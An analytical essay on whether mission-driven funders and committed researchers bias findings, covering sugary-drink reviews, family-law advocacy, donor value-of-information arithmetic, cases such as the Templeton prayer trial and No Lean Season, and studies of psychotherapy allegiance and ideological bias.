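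Reviewers with ties to food or drinks companies concluded in five of six cases that the evidence did not establish a link with weight gain, compared with two of twelve cases for reviewers without such ties. The risk ratio is 5, with a confidence interval from 1.29 to 19.34, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

Allison co-wrote two of the six industry-tied reviews, one with ties to Coca-Cola and PepsiCo and the other to the sugar company Tate & Lyle. The split remains without those two reviews, since three of the other four found no established link.

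The exception among the six had support from the Institute for Public Health and Water Research. That review concluded that consuming fewer drinks with calories may help people manage their weight, which would suit anyone promoting water. If Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues had classified funders by the conclusion that would benefit them, the split might have been even clearer, as it was for the reviews of artificial sweeteners that rival industries paid for.

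A split of this kind doesn't show which side is biased. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues considered whether the independent researchers were biased and thought it less likely. One of their reasons was that companies want to sell products, while researchers want the truth or, at worst, a better career. This reasoning leaves out the motive Cope and Allison had proposed, a wish to do good.

Their other reason, that newer and better trials had found an effect, is more persuasive. In the best of these, 641 Dutch children drank either a sugary or a sugar-free drink every day for 18 months, and neither they nor the investigators knew which. *Targeting Overconsumption of Sugar-Sweetened Beverages vs. Overall Poor Diet Quality* gives the average weight gains as 7.37 kg with sugar and 6.35 kg without. Another trial, of 224 overweight and obese adolescents, found a benefit after a year of cutting down on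 sugary drinks, but *The negative impact of sugar-sweetened beverages on children’s health* reports that the difference was no longer significant a year after the programme stopped.

Many authors who had overstated the earlier trials were therefore right that sugary drinks cause weight gain, even though they had misreported the evidence. But the Dutch trial appeared in 2012, and all six industry-tied reviews came out in 2011 or earlier. By then, reviewers without ties had blamed the drinks in six of their seven conclusions. Given the evidence available at the time, industry-tied reviewers may have demanded too much proof, or independent reviewers may have accepted too little. The later trial supports one group's conclusion, but it doesn't show which group reasoned badly.

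The same difficulty affects a larger test by Litman, Gortmaker and colleagues. *Are All Conflicts Alike?* examined 133 articles from 2001 to 2013 on the health effects of sugary drinks. Adverse effects appeared in 82% of the independent studies and 7% of the industry-funded ones. Because scientists had since reached a consensus that the drinks are harmful, Litman and colleagues concluded that financial bias had dominated the field, and that journals are wrong to treat financial and non-financial conflicts as equal.

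Scoring studies against a consensus works only if zeal did not help create that consensus. The Dutch trial makes it unlikely that zeal produced all of it, but the independent studies could still have exaggerated the size of the harm. One member of the team, Cara Ebbeling, had also led one of the two trials in Cope and Allison's citation count, so people on both sides were already involved in the dispute.

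These studies also compare company funding mostly with public funding. Of the 11 reviews without industry ties in Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues' sample, seven had support from governments, universities or academic research centres, and four did not report their funding. None named an advocacy group or a campaigning foundation as a funder. Cope and Allison's citation count has a similar limit, because it measures how authors described two trials, not whether campaigning funders had paid them.

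To connect white hat bias with funders, someone would have to sort the citing papers by funder, separating foundations that campaign against sugary drinks from government agencies. Papers with campaigning funders might overstate the trials more often than the rest. If the rates were the same, that would point to beliefs shared across the field regardless of funding.

### Advocacy in family law

A similar complaint comes from research on divorce and custody, where the disputes are about children's welfare and no industry is obviously to blame. *“Bending” Evidence for a Cause* (Emery, Holtzworth-Munroe and colleagues, 2016) describes *scholar-advocacy bias*, the use of social science methods or one's standing as an expert to make an advocate's claims look legitimate while misrepresenting research. Like white hat bias, it can be unintentional.

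Their main example is whether babies and toddlers whose parents have separated should spend nights in both homes. Few studies address the question directly, but courts must still decide cases. They say advocates on such questions used the little research available to support their own position, regardless of its quality or limits. They list same-sex parenting, domestic violence and the relocation of one parent among other subjects at risk of the same misuse.

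Emery and colleagues trace part of the problem to the difference between science and law. Lawyers are supposed to make the best case for one side and leave the other to their opponents, while scientists are supposed to volunteer the weaknesses of a study. A scientist who volunteers weaknesses in court or before a legislature sounds less convincing than one who doesn't. Advocates can also reverse the burden of proof by defending a claim on the grounds that nobody has disproved it, when science requires the person making the claim to supply the evidence.

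This argument rests on examples, not on counts like Cope and Allison's, and people on either side of a custody debate could accuse each other of the same bias. It does suggest that commitment to a cause does more damage in fields with little research. Public investment in research on civil court matters has remained low, so the studies that judges need are scarce or missing. One overstated finding can then spread widely before anyone has the data to correct it.

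## The view that philanthropists need the truth about the risks they fund work on

A company can profit from research that wrongly favours its product, because its customers bear the loss. But if research exaggerates a harm that a donor wants to reduce, the donor spends money on a small problem instead of a larger one. Righteous zeal might tempt such a donor to exaggerate, as Cope and Allison feared, but on this view the same zeal also gives the donor a reason to find out how large the problem is.

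The argument applies even to donors who aren't fair-minded, because someone who cares only about saving lives should especially want to know if their money is going to the wrong place.

### What the truth is worth to a donor

The *value of information* is how much better someone can expect to do by learning a fact before making a decision. Suppose a donor has $10 million to spend on either malaria nets or filters that remove a contaminant from drinking water. The nets would save 2,000 lives. The donor thinks there is a 60% chance that the contaminant is a serious danger, in which case the filters would save 4,000 lives, and a 40% chance that it is a minor one, in which case they would save 500.

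| What the donor does | Lives saved if the danger is serious (60%) | Lives saved if it is minor (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys nets | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Buys filters | 4,000 | 500 | 2,600 |
| Learns the truth, then chooses | 4,000 | 2,000 | 3,200 |

Without research, the donor should buy filters. Learning the truth first would raise the average number of lives saved from 2,600 to 3,200, so the information is worth 600 lives. If lives saved rise in proportion to spending, the donor could pay almost $1.9 million for a study that settled the question and still save as many lives on average as by buying filters without it.

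All 600 lives come from the case in which the study produces the unwelcome result that the danger is minor. The donor already planned to buy filters, so a finding of serious danger changes nothing. A study that always reported serious danger would be worth nothing to this donor, and one that missed half of the minor cases would be worth only 300 lives.

### When a donor has less use for the truth

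The calculation assumes that the donor is willing to buy nets. A foundation set up to clean drinking water would buy filters whatever the study found, so it would gain nothing from learning that nets are better.

Foundations also act through people who have their own interests. If the contaminant turns out to be minor, switching the money to malaria would benefit people at risk of the disease, but the head of the water programme may lose their job. A founder who has warned governments about the contaminant also has a reputation to protect. Without falsifying anything, either of them can put off commissioning the study, or ask for another if they dislike the first one's result.

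Fear of a catastrophe can make accuracy less useful even to a donor with no such interests. Suppose the filters would save a million lives, instead of 4,000, if the danger is serious. They are then the better purchase as long as the chance of serious danger is above about 0.15%. Research that cut the donor's estimate from 60% to 5% would be a large scientific correction, but the donor would still buy filters. This is rational, because missing the catastrophe would be far worse than wasting $10 million. The donor needs accurate figures again only when choosing between several possible catastrophes.

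Some donors take this reasoning to an extreme. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, described supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on dangers from advanced AI. Most of those he met argued that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. Karnofsky rejected the argument and noted that MIRI itself consistently opposed arguments of this kind. Almost no research finding could give a donor who accepts the argument a reason to stop giving.

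### Research meant to persuade

Companies also need accurate answers for some decisions, such as whether to keep developing a drug. They want favourable answers because doctors, regulators and customers will read the research. A donor who funds research to persuade a government has much the same incentive.

In the water example, a government might have $100 million, ten times the donor's budget. It would buy filters if a study found serious danger and otherwise build a stadium, which would save nobody. The filters would save 40,000 lives if the danger were serious and 5,000 if it were minor. An honest study would lead to an average of 24,000 lives saved (60% of 40,000). By the donor's own reckoning, a study that always reported serious danger would lead to an average of 26,000 if the government believed it, 2,000 more than the honest study, because the government would also buy filters when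 the danger was minor.

The honest study becomes the better one if the government would otherwise buy malaria nets, which would save 20,000 lives. It then leads to an average of 32,000 lives saved, while the exaggerated study still leads to 26,000. A donor trying to direct other people's money therefore has a reason to be accurate only if the donor values what that money would otherwise buy, and campaigners often think poorly of the alternative.

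A donor who is already certain of the danger has even less reason to want an impartial study. The donor expects the study to confirm the danger and would regard any other result as an error that could lead to 40,000 deaths.

A government that knew the study always reported serious danger would learn nothing from it, but a smaller bias can influence even a government that knows about it. Suppose the government will act only if it thinks serious danger is at least 70% likely, and it initially puts the likelihood at 60%. The study always detects a serious danger, but it also raises a false alarm in 60% of the cases where the danger is minor. In 100 such situations it would raise 60 true alarms and 24 false ones. An alarm would be right 71% of the time, so the government should act on it even if it knew exactly how the study was biased. It would then buy filters 84 times, instead of 60 times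 with an accurate study.

### Unwelcome results that funders published

The John Templeton Foundation, which promotes better relations between science and religion, has paid for both persuasion and rigorous testing. *Hold the Prayers* (Silk, 2006) described the foundation's early support for a body that publicised the health benefits of religion. A $20,000 grant, for example, would pay $2,000 for each article placed in a popular magazine.

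The foundation later put $2.4 million into a trial of whether prayers by strangers help heart patients recover. *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)* (Benson, Dusek and colleagues, 2006) reported the results for 1,802 bypass patients at six US hospitals, who were randomly assigned to three groups. Members of three Christian communities, who knew only each patient's first name and last initial, prayed for two of the groups for 14 days, starting the night before surgery. The nurses and auditors who checked for complications did not know which group a patient was in.

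| Group | Complication rate assumed in planning the trial | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| No prayers from the study, patient unsure | 50% | 51% |
| Prayers, patient unsure | 40% | 52% |
| Prayers, patient certain of them | 30% | 59% |

The prayers had no detectable benefit, and patients who knew about them did worse than patients who received them without knowing. Benson and colleagues reported this plainly, but they were gentler about other signs of harm. Their abstract describes major complications as "similar" across the groups. Among patients who were unsure whether they would receive prayers, 18% of those who did had a major complication, compared with 13% of those who didn't (p = 0.027). Benson and colleagues said that both this difference and the excess of complications among patients who knew about the prayers might be due to chance. Silk quotes an editorial in the same journal that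 asked whether they would have dismissed a benefit so briefly. The team submitted its paper in January 2005, more than four years after the last patients enrolled in November 2000.

The foundation posted the result on its website and, according to Fractalog's blog post *Scientific Methodology vs. Prayer*, called the contrast with an earlier positive study "clear and definitive". But it kept funding research on healing prayer. *Big Questions About Templeton* (2015), from Political Research Associates, a group critical of the foundation, reports that one of the foundation's projects gave $150,000 towards research that included testing 24 people in Mozambique before and after healing prayer. The researcher reported improvements in hearing and vision. A before-and-after comparison of 24 people is far weaker evidence than a randomised trial of 1,802.

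The John Templeton Foundation later announced a study of how prayer affects the people who pray, and dismissed research on its effects on others as a scientific and theological "dead end". The philosopher Stephen Law objected in *Templeton announce new prayer study. But what about their old one* (2017). He praised the original trial as good science but argued that a positive result would have been hailed as a breakthrough. A researcher writing on the foundation's website made the kind of argument Law had in mind, calling such studies possibly "ill advised" and saying it was foreseeable from the start that they would not settle the debate. The accuracy argument predicts that funders will drop a line of research after a null result. But a funder learns little from a trial if it would have believed a positive result and decides after a null one that the question was never testable.

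The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation had far more money at stake in its work on teaching. Education Week (2017) reported that the foundation had spent over $700 million on teacher evaluation by late 2013. One of its programmes ran from 2009 to 2016 in three school districts and four groups of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. These sites rated teachers on classroom observations and students' test results, then used the ratings in decisions about training, pay and dismissal. The programme cost $597 million, of which the foundation paid $237 million.

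The foundation asked the RAND Corporation and the American Institutes for Research to evaluate the programme. *Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching Enhanced How Teachers Are Evaluated* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) compared the sites with similar ones that had not taken part. With minor exceptions, students' test results and graduation rates were not dramatically better. High-school English results improved in the charter schools and in Pittsburgh, but mathematics results in the charter schools' lower grades got worse. Most sites ended up rating only 1 or 2% of teachers ineffective. Weak teachers became more likely to leave, but good ones were no more likely to stay.

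Education Next's *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes* argued that the wording of the evaluators' summary understated results that were generally "null to negative".

Bill Gates changed course despite having publicly committed himself to the idea. *Gates Reaffirms K-12 Priorities Amid Shifting Political Landscape* (Klein, 2015) reported that in October 2015, in his first major education speech in seven years, he made clear that the foundation was not backing away from teacher effectiveness. The evaluators published interim estimates of the effect on students in September 2016. Thirteen months later, Gates announced that the foundation would stop investing directly in new initiatives based on teacher ratings and would put close to $1.7 billion over five years into other work in schools, such as curricula and networks of schools. He announced this before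 the final report appeared in June 2018.

In his speech *Council of the Great City Schools*, Gates (2017) did not describe the programme as a failure or mention the evaluation. He promised to keep encouraging schools to use teacher-evaluation systems to improve teaching, and said the foundation's research had helped states across the country build such systems. Stecher and colleagues note that three of the four states in their study introduced teacher evaluation with consequences while the programme was running. The policy had therefore spread widely before anyone knew whether it helped students. This also made the programme's effect harder to measure, because some of the comparison schools were now under similar rules.

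No Lean Season is the case closest to that of the donor choosing between nets and filters. The charity Evidence Action ran the programme, which lent poor farm labourers in Bangladesh about $20 to travel for work in the hungry months before harvest. Trials in 2008 and 2014 had found that the offer raised the share of households sending someone away to work by 25 to 40 percentage points, from about 35%. GiveWell named the programme one of its top charities in November 2017, estimating that it did about five times as much good per dollar as giving people cash.

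That same season Evidence Action offered loans to 158,155 households, up from 16,268 the year before, and ran another randomised trial with outside researchers. The Global Innovation Fund, which invests in development projects, supported a trial of the expansion. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* reports that the 2017 trial found no effect on migration and no significant effect on income or consumption. GiveWell halved its estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness and, with Evidence Action's agreement, removed the programme from its list of top charities. Evidence Action had raised $11 million for the expansion, according to WJCT's *Why This Charity Has Stopped Asking For Money*, but it stopped seeking donations for the programme.

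Evidence Action closed the programme in 2019. *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* gives the trial as one of two reasons. The other was that Evidence Action had ended its contract with the local organisation that ran the programme, after allegations of bribery that investigators could not corroborate. Finding a new partner for a programme with disappointing results did not seem worthwhile. GiveWell planned to have the leftover money it had directed to the programme moved to a deworming programme, and its *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* records that the money was moved.

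A later analysis, *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023), found evidence that loan officers had concentrated on people who were already planning to travel. Everyone from the donors to the borrowers wanted the loans to help people who couldn't otherwise afford to go, but the lender judged its officers by the number of loans they made, and those already planning to travel were the safest choice. A foundation that judges its programme staff by how much attention their cause attracts could have the same problem with research.

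The analysis also shows why one disappointing trial may be incomplete evidence about a programme. In 2018 the offer raised migration by 12 percentage points in the districts where the early trials took place, but had no effect in new districts. Karim Naguib, one of the researchers, modelled when a funder should test a programme again and found that relying on a single study produced much worse results over time than choosing carefully when to retest.

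These cases show that committed funders sometimes pay for studies with unwelcome results and see them published. They can't show how often this happens, because studies that funders bury go unreported. All three studies were also large and hard to hide. Benson's team had published the design of the prayer trial in 2002, so people would have noticed if the results had never appeared. To estimate a rate, someone would need to list every study that a set of foundations commissioned, before the results were in, and then count how many unwelcome results were made public.

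The three studies also tested remedies, not the size of a problem. A foundation can give up a remedy and keep working on the same problem. The Gates Foundation went on funding schools, and GiveWell went on recommending charities that help poor people. A finding that the problem itself is small would threaten much more, including the reason for employing the staff who work on it.

### Karnofsky's change of mind about AI

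Karnofsky's views are a rare published example of a funder changing his mind about a cause. He helped lead Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. He first came across the idea that advanced AI might pursue goals at odds with human values in 2007. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI, arguing that its supporters had not explained why future AI systems would be "agents" that act by themselves rather than "tools" that people use. He also took the silence of relevant experts as a sign that they had strong counterarguments.

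Between 2013 and 2015 he came to think the counterarguments did not exist. After moving to San Francisco he met more people who worked on AI, and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risk but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but it drew considerable praise, and he found the criticisms unconvincing. Progress in machine learning also made him doubt that tools would be easier to build than agents.

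In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described moving from sceptic to advocate on AI risk and said he wasn't certain he had been right to do so. He had previously staked his reputation on the sceptical view, arguing for it publicly and in detail. His change of mind was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund work on AI risk, because the organisation gave great weight to the views of individual leaders.

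But he changed his mind toward seeing a larger risk, and he did so before Open Philanthropy had a large programme or staff whose jobs depended on the answer. His evidence was mostly about how experts reacted, not about the size of the risk. His reasoning was also partly circular. He came to trust the effective altruism community, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, partly because he decided it had been right about AI, and that trust made him more inclined to believe its arguments about AI. He also resolved to give less weight in future to a lack of expert endorsement, which would make it harder for expert indifference to change his mind back.

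Karnofsky would now have more to lose by changing his mind back. In 2023 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours disclosed that his wife was president of the AI company Anthropic, and that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and later joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. None of this can explain his original change of mind, because Anthropic did not exist in 2016. A harder test of the accuracy argument would be whether a funder with an established AI safety programme would publish evidence of a much smaller risk and then move its money elsewhere.

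## Measuring a funding effect when the sponsor seeks no profit

To measure the average bias in research paid for by mission-driven funders, researchers need to count results across many studies, and they have mostly done this for studies paid for by companies. Graham, Karnes and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for stratified conflicts of interest policies in research contexts*, reviewed 167 articles that measured how funding or authors' financial ties affect drug and device research, and 164 of them (98.2%) examined industry sponsorship.

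That percentage exaggerates the neglect of other funders. Graham and colleagues searched only for articles on industry funding or conflicts of interest, so they would have missed any article about foundation grants alone. Their review is better evidence of how coarse the measurements are. Most of the 164 articles recorded only whether a company had paid. Only seven distinguished between kinds of industry funding, and none tested whether larger sums had larger effects.

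### Why the comparison group can hide a lean

Comparing two groups of studies can't show where an unbiased group would have been. Suppose that 70% of company-funded studies favour a product, compared with 50% of studies funded by non-profit organisations. Any of these situations would produce those figures:

| Favourable rate without any bias | Company-funded studies (70%) | Non-profit-funded studies (50%) |
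|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 points too high | Accurate |
| 60% | 10 points too high | 10 points too low |
| 70% | Accurate | 20 points too low |
| 40% | 30 points too high | 10 points too high |

Researchers who use non-profit funding as the neutral comparison assume that the top row is true. Because the risk ratio is 1.4 in every row, the data cannot show whether this assumption is wrong. The bottom row could arise if patients' charities also hoped that the product worked, and the comparison would then understate the companies' bias.

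Sorting funders by the result they want reveals more. One article in Graham and colleagues' review covered 542 psychiatry studies. Results were positive in 78% of the studies sponsored by the drug's maker, 48% of those with no drug-company sponsor and 28% of those sponsored by a competitor. The same reversal appeared in the eight reviews of artificial sweeteners, a much smaller sample. But two other articles in Graham and colleagues' review also compared makers with competitors and found no significant difference.

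Researchers can sort foundations this way only if the data identify them, and studies group them inconsistently. Zahedi Tajrishi, Rashedi and colleagues, in *Funding Sources and the Online and Academic Impact of Cardiovascular Trials*, put companies and non-profit organisations together as "private" funders. They found that privately funded trials with positive results had a median of 705 citations, against 383 for those with negative results, while publicly funded trials showed no such gap. A reader can't tell whether charities' trials followed the companies' pattern or the government's. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* instead puts non-profit foundations under "Other", along with universities, hospitals and some government agencies.

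### Trials with and without a company's money

The best-known comparison of for-profit and non-profit funders is by Paul Ridker and Jose Torres (2006). They examined heart-disease trials that compared one treatment directly with another and were published in three leading medical journals between 2000 and 2005. Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?* reports that the newer treatment did better in 67.2% of trials funded only by for-profit organisations and 49.0% of those funded by non-profits. For drugs alone, the figures were 65.5% and 39.5%. The non-profit group included state and federal agencies as well as foundations.

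Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, examined 509 trials that the same three journals published between 2013 and 2015. For each trial, they calculated an odds ratio for a good outcome with the new treatment. They then averaged these ratios by type of funder, rather than counting how many trials favoured the new treatment.

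| Funder | Trials | Average odds ratio for a good outcome | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit only | 148 | 1.92 | 1.72 to 2.14 |
| Mixed | 117 | 1.34 | 1.25 to 1.43 |
| Non-profit only | 244 | 1.32 | 1.26 to 1.39 |

New treatments therefore looked considerably better in company-funded trials, but the two kinds of funder were testing different things. Of the for-profit trials, 80% tested drugs, compared with 38% of the non-profit trials. Another 18% of the non-profit trials tested ways of changing people's behaviour, which none of the for-profit trials did. When Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado left out the drug trials, the odds ratios were 1.44 in for-profit trials and 1.38 in non-profit trials, and the difference was not significant.

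Within drug trials, the gap was widest for *surrogate endpoints*, measures such as blood tests and scans that stand in for what happens to the patient. Company-funded trials with these endpoints had an average odds ratio of 4.10, compared with 1.66 for non-profit trials, though the non-profit group had only 11 trials. A smaller gap probably exists for clinical outcomes, such as deaths and strokes. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado report no difference by funder for these outcomes, but the averages were 1.55 (1.43 to 1.67) for company-funded trials and 1.29 (1.18 to 1.43) for non-profit ones, and intervals that meet only at their ends usually indicate a significant difference.

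Other comparisons have similar limits. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* reports positive main results in 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of the rest. The difference was no longer significant within trials that used the same kind of comparison treatment, but only 37 trials had no industry funding, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. *Impact of Funding Source on Clinical Trial Results Including Cardiovascular Outcome Trials* (2015) drew its trials from a public registry to reduce the problem of unpublished results. It compared 226 industry trials with 226 sponsored by the US National Institutes of Health and found an odds ratio of 3.90 for a favourable result. This comparison group is clearly defined, but a government agency sponsored all of its trials, so the study doesn't measure the effect of foundation funding.

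Non-profit trials report favourable results less often, which may be because their funders exaggerate less and may also be because they take on harder problems. A company usually pays for a large trial only after its product has done well in smaller ones, whereas a public agency might test an exercise programme that nobody owns and few people have studied.

The rate of favourable results can't show that non-profit funders are free of bias towards their own causes. In these studies, "favourable" means favourable to the new treatment, which is what the company selling it wants. A foundation that promotes natural childbirth might want a new drug for use in labour to fail, while a charity that raises money to cure a disease would want a new drug for that disease to succeed. If both funders got the answers they wanted, their trials might favour the new treatment about half the time. Ridker and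 Torres's 49.0% could therefore reflect either neutrality or two strong and opposite biases.

The *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that trials without industry funding can be biased too. But the figure it gives there is the Cochrane review's ratio of industry to non-industry conclusions, which can't show how large any non-industry bias is.

### Therapists who test their own therapies

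Some researchers have measured how investigators' beliefs affect findings when no sponsor is involved. The largest body of this work is on the allegiance effect in psychotherapy trials.

Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) cite a 1999 analysis by Lester Luborsky and others in which researchers' allegiances explained 69% of the variance in outcomes between therapies. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.262 between allegiance and outcome. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it explains, so this is about 7%, a tenth of the earlier figure. Munder and colleagues call the effect moderate and robust. They also found that its size varied with whether the meta-analysts believed in allegiance bias, so those beliefs may have biased the estimates.

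A correlation between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and its trial results doesn't show that allegiance changes the results, because researchers may prefer a therapy that works better. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues tested this in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* (2012) by looking only at therapies for post-traumatic stress disorder that they considered equally effective. If allegiance merely reflected which therapy was better, it should have predicted nothing in these 29 comparisons, but it explained 12% of the variance. This is good evidence that the allegiance effect isn't just a result of differences in efficacy, provided that the therapies really were equally effective.

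Researchers' allegiance to a therapy could affect a trial if they test it, without meaning to be unfair, against a poorly conceived version of its rival. *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, a 2011 meta-analysis of 79 comparisons, found a stronger link between allegiance and outcome where the methods were weaker. Part of the link was explained by differences in how well conceived the two treatments were.

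*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) covered 240 trials from 30 Cochrane meta-analyses, mostly comparing therapies with ordinary care, a waiting list or no treatment. Two team members judged whether each trial's researchers had an allegiance to the therapy from the trial report's introduction, methods and references, without looking at the results. For each meta-analysis, the team calculated a ratio of odds ratios, the measure that Nejstgaard and colleagues later used for commercial funding. On average, the therapy looked better where the researchers had an allegiance to it, with a ratio of 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66), although the difference went the other way in 12 of the 30 meta-analyses.

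The effect was concentrated where the believer controlled the treatment:

| Trials | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher developed the therapy and also trained or supervised the therapists | 2.39 | 1.15 to 4.99 |
| Nobody checked that therapists delivered the therapy as intended | 1.54 | 1.01 to 2.35 |
| Someone checked | 0.99 | 0.62 to 1.56 |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.07 | 0.85 to 1.34 |

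Nejstgaard and colleagues' ratio for trials at risk of influence from a commercial funder, expressed in the same direction, is about 1.14 (1.03 to 1.27). Because the intervals overlap, the comparison doesn't establish that belief distorts trials more than company money does, but it also doesn't support the idea that belief is a minor problem.

Beliefs about a treatment can affect results unusually easily in psychotherapy research, because therapists always know which treatment they are providing. The inventor of a therapy may also deliver it better than anyone else, and may earn money from books and training courses. A foundation does not provide the treatment itself, so its preferences could affect results only through the people it funds.

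Critics have also questioned how researchers measure allegiance. The National Elf Service commentary *Researcher allegiance* points out that a widely used coding scheme came from Bruce Wampold, a leading advocate of the idea that all psychotherapies work through common factors. If he is right, any result in which one therapy beats another needs some other explanation, and allegiance would provide it. Dragioti and colleagues used a scale that Wampold had proposed, and he worked on the 2012 study of trauma therapies.

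The newest test is less clear. Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, examined 50 studies that compared humanistic therapies with other kinds. Allegiance made a significant difference for only two of five outcomes, and they concluded that there was "no clear evidence" that it mattered. One of the two was symptoms at follow-up, where humanistic therapy did worse than the other therapies by about 0.37 standard deviations when the researchers or therapists had an allegiance against it, and by 0.16 in the other studies. The difference between these two groups of studies was almost as large for symptoms at the end of treatment, but it was not statistically significant. These results are compatible with either a modest allegiance effect or none.

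### Researchers with different views and the same data

Psychotherapy researchers choose their own trials, so the effects of their beliefs are hard to separate from those of their circumstances. An experiment on immigration research largely avoided this problem by giving teams of social scientists the same data and asking them all whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes such as health care and housing. Before the analysis began, each participant said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed.

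*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) later used the experiment to study the effect of these views. It analysed 1,253 statistical models from 158 researchers in 71 teams. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it raised support for social programmes, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. Adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience, the gap was 0.085 on the scale of the estimates, with a standard error of 0.031. This is about the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the estimates.

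Most estimates were close to zero whatever the team's views, but the groups differed more at the extremes. A significant negative effect appeared in 11.9% of models from anti-immigration teams and 2.8% of models from pro-immigration teams.

Borjas and Breznau traced 68% of the gap to combinations of five choices, such as which countries to include and whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as net arrivals each year. Each choice can be defended, so no one needed to falsify anything to get these results. Other participants graded the research designs without knowing who had made them or what results they had produced, and gave the moderate teams higher marks than either of the committed groups.

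The original report on the experiment, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, concluded that prior beliefs "barely predict" the results. Borjas and Breznau, one of whom helped run the experiment, say the findings differ because the earlier analysis held the teams' modelling decisions constant. If researchers' views affect the results through those decisions, holding the decisions constant removes that effect.

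Borjas and Breznau's own result also depends on statistical choices. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) reproduced the numbers but found that the original coding of disciplines effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. The model compared teams within the same discipline category, and each of these four was alone in its category. When Auspurg and Brüderl recoded the disciplines to include them, the effect was no longer significant.

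The adjustment for discipline also creates most of the effect. Without adjustment, the average estimates were 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, a gap of 0.033. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* reports Auspurg and Brüderl's complaint that Borjas and Breznau never explained why differences between disciplines would hide the rest of the effect.

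Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error was "simply false" and that nothing in the critique required them to change their conclusions. They found an effect in 88.2% of the 883 alternative models they tested, using a lenient significance threshold (p < 0.10), while Auspurg and Brüderl found one in only 3 of 84. Evidently, the choice of alternative models can also determine whether researchers find an effect.

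The finding is too fragile to support a strong conclusion. Only nine teams opposed immigration, and Borjas and Breznau call their analysis exploratory. It is also uncertain what the teams wanted to find. A reader of the blog post remarked that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state, so they would welcome a result showing that it does.

Differences between teams might not come from bias. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, re-examined an earlier experiment of this kind and found that the teams had interpreted a vague question differently. Once the question was precise, the answers fell within a narrow range.

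### How to measure the lean of cause funders

A convincing study would start with one narrow question that funders with opposing causes have both paid to investigate. Suppose one nonprofit foundation campaigns against beef and another supports traditional cattle ranching. Each has funded 100 studies of whether replacing beef with beans lowers the risk of heart disease, and a research council with no stake in the answer has funded another 100.

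| Funder | Studies | Find that replacing beef helps | Find what the funder wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-beef foundation | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Ranching foundation | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Both foundations together | 200 | 100 | 140 |
| Research council | 100 | 50 | No preference |

A conventional analysis would group the two foundations as "non-profit". Half of their combined studies find a benefit, the same share as at the research council, so the odds ratio is 1 and the foundations appear unbiased. When the foundations are analyzed separately, their odds of finding a benefit are 70/30 (2.33) and 30/70 (0.43), an odds ratio of 5.4 between them.

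Pooling can also create a misleading pattern. If the ranching foundation had funded only 20 studies, 6 of which found a benefit, the combined figure would be 76 out of 120, or 63%. Non-profit funders would then seem mildly biased against beef, even though each foundation's bias had not changed.

Comparing opposed funders also addresses the objection that a funder may simply be right, as it did with the sweetener reviews. This works only if all the studies replace beef with the same food. The research council's studies can help estimate how much each foundation contributes to the gap between their results, but only if the council is unbiased.

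Two coders should record each foundation's preferred conclusion, or the lack of one, using only documents that predate the research. Different coders, who don't know who funded each study, should code the findings. Dragioti and colleagues showed that something similar is feasible, with two coders agreeing on 216 of 240 trials. Publishing the coding rules in advance would prevent much of the kind of argument that followed the immigration study.

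The coders should record each study's numerical results separately from its conclusions. If the foundations' results are similar but their conclusions differ, the likely cause is spin. If the results differ, the cause is in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. Success rates can also mislead, because a non-inferiority trial succeeds if the new treatment is not much worse than the old one. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reported on an analysis of heart trials that found no difference in estimated treatment effects between those with and without industry funding. This may be partly because industry ran non-inferiority trials more often.

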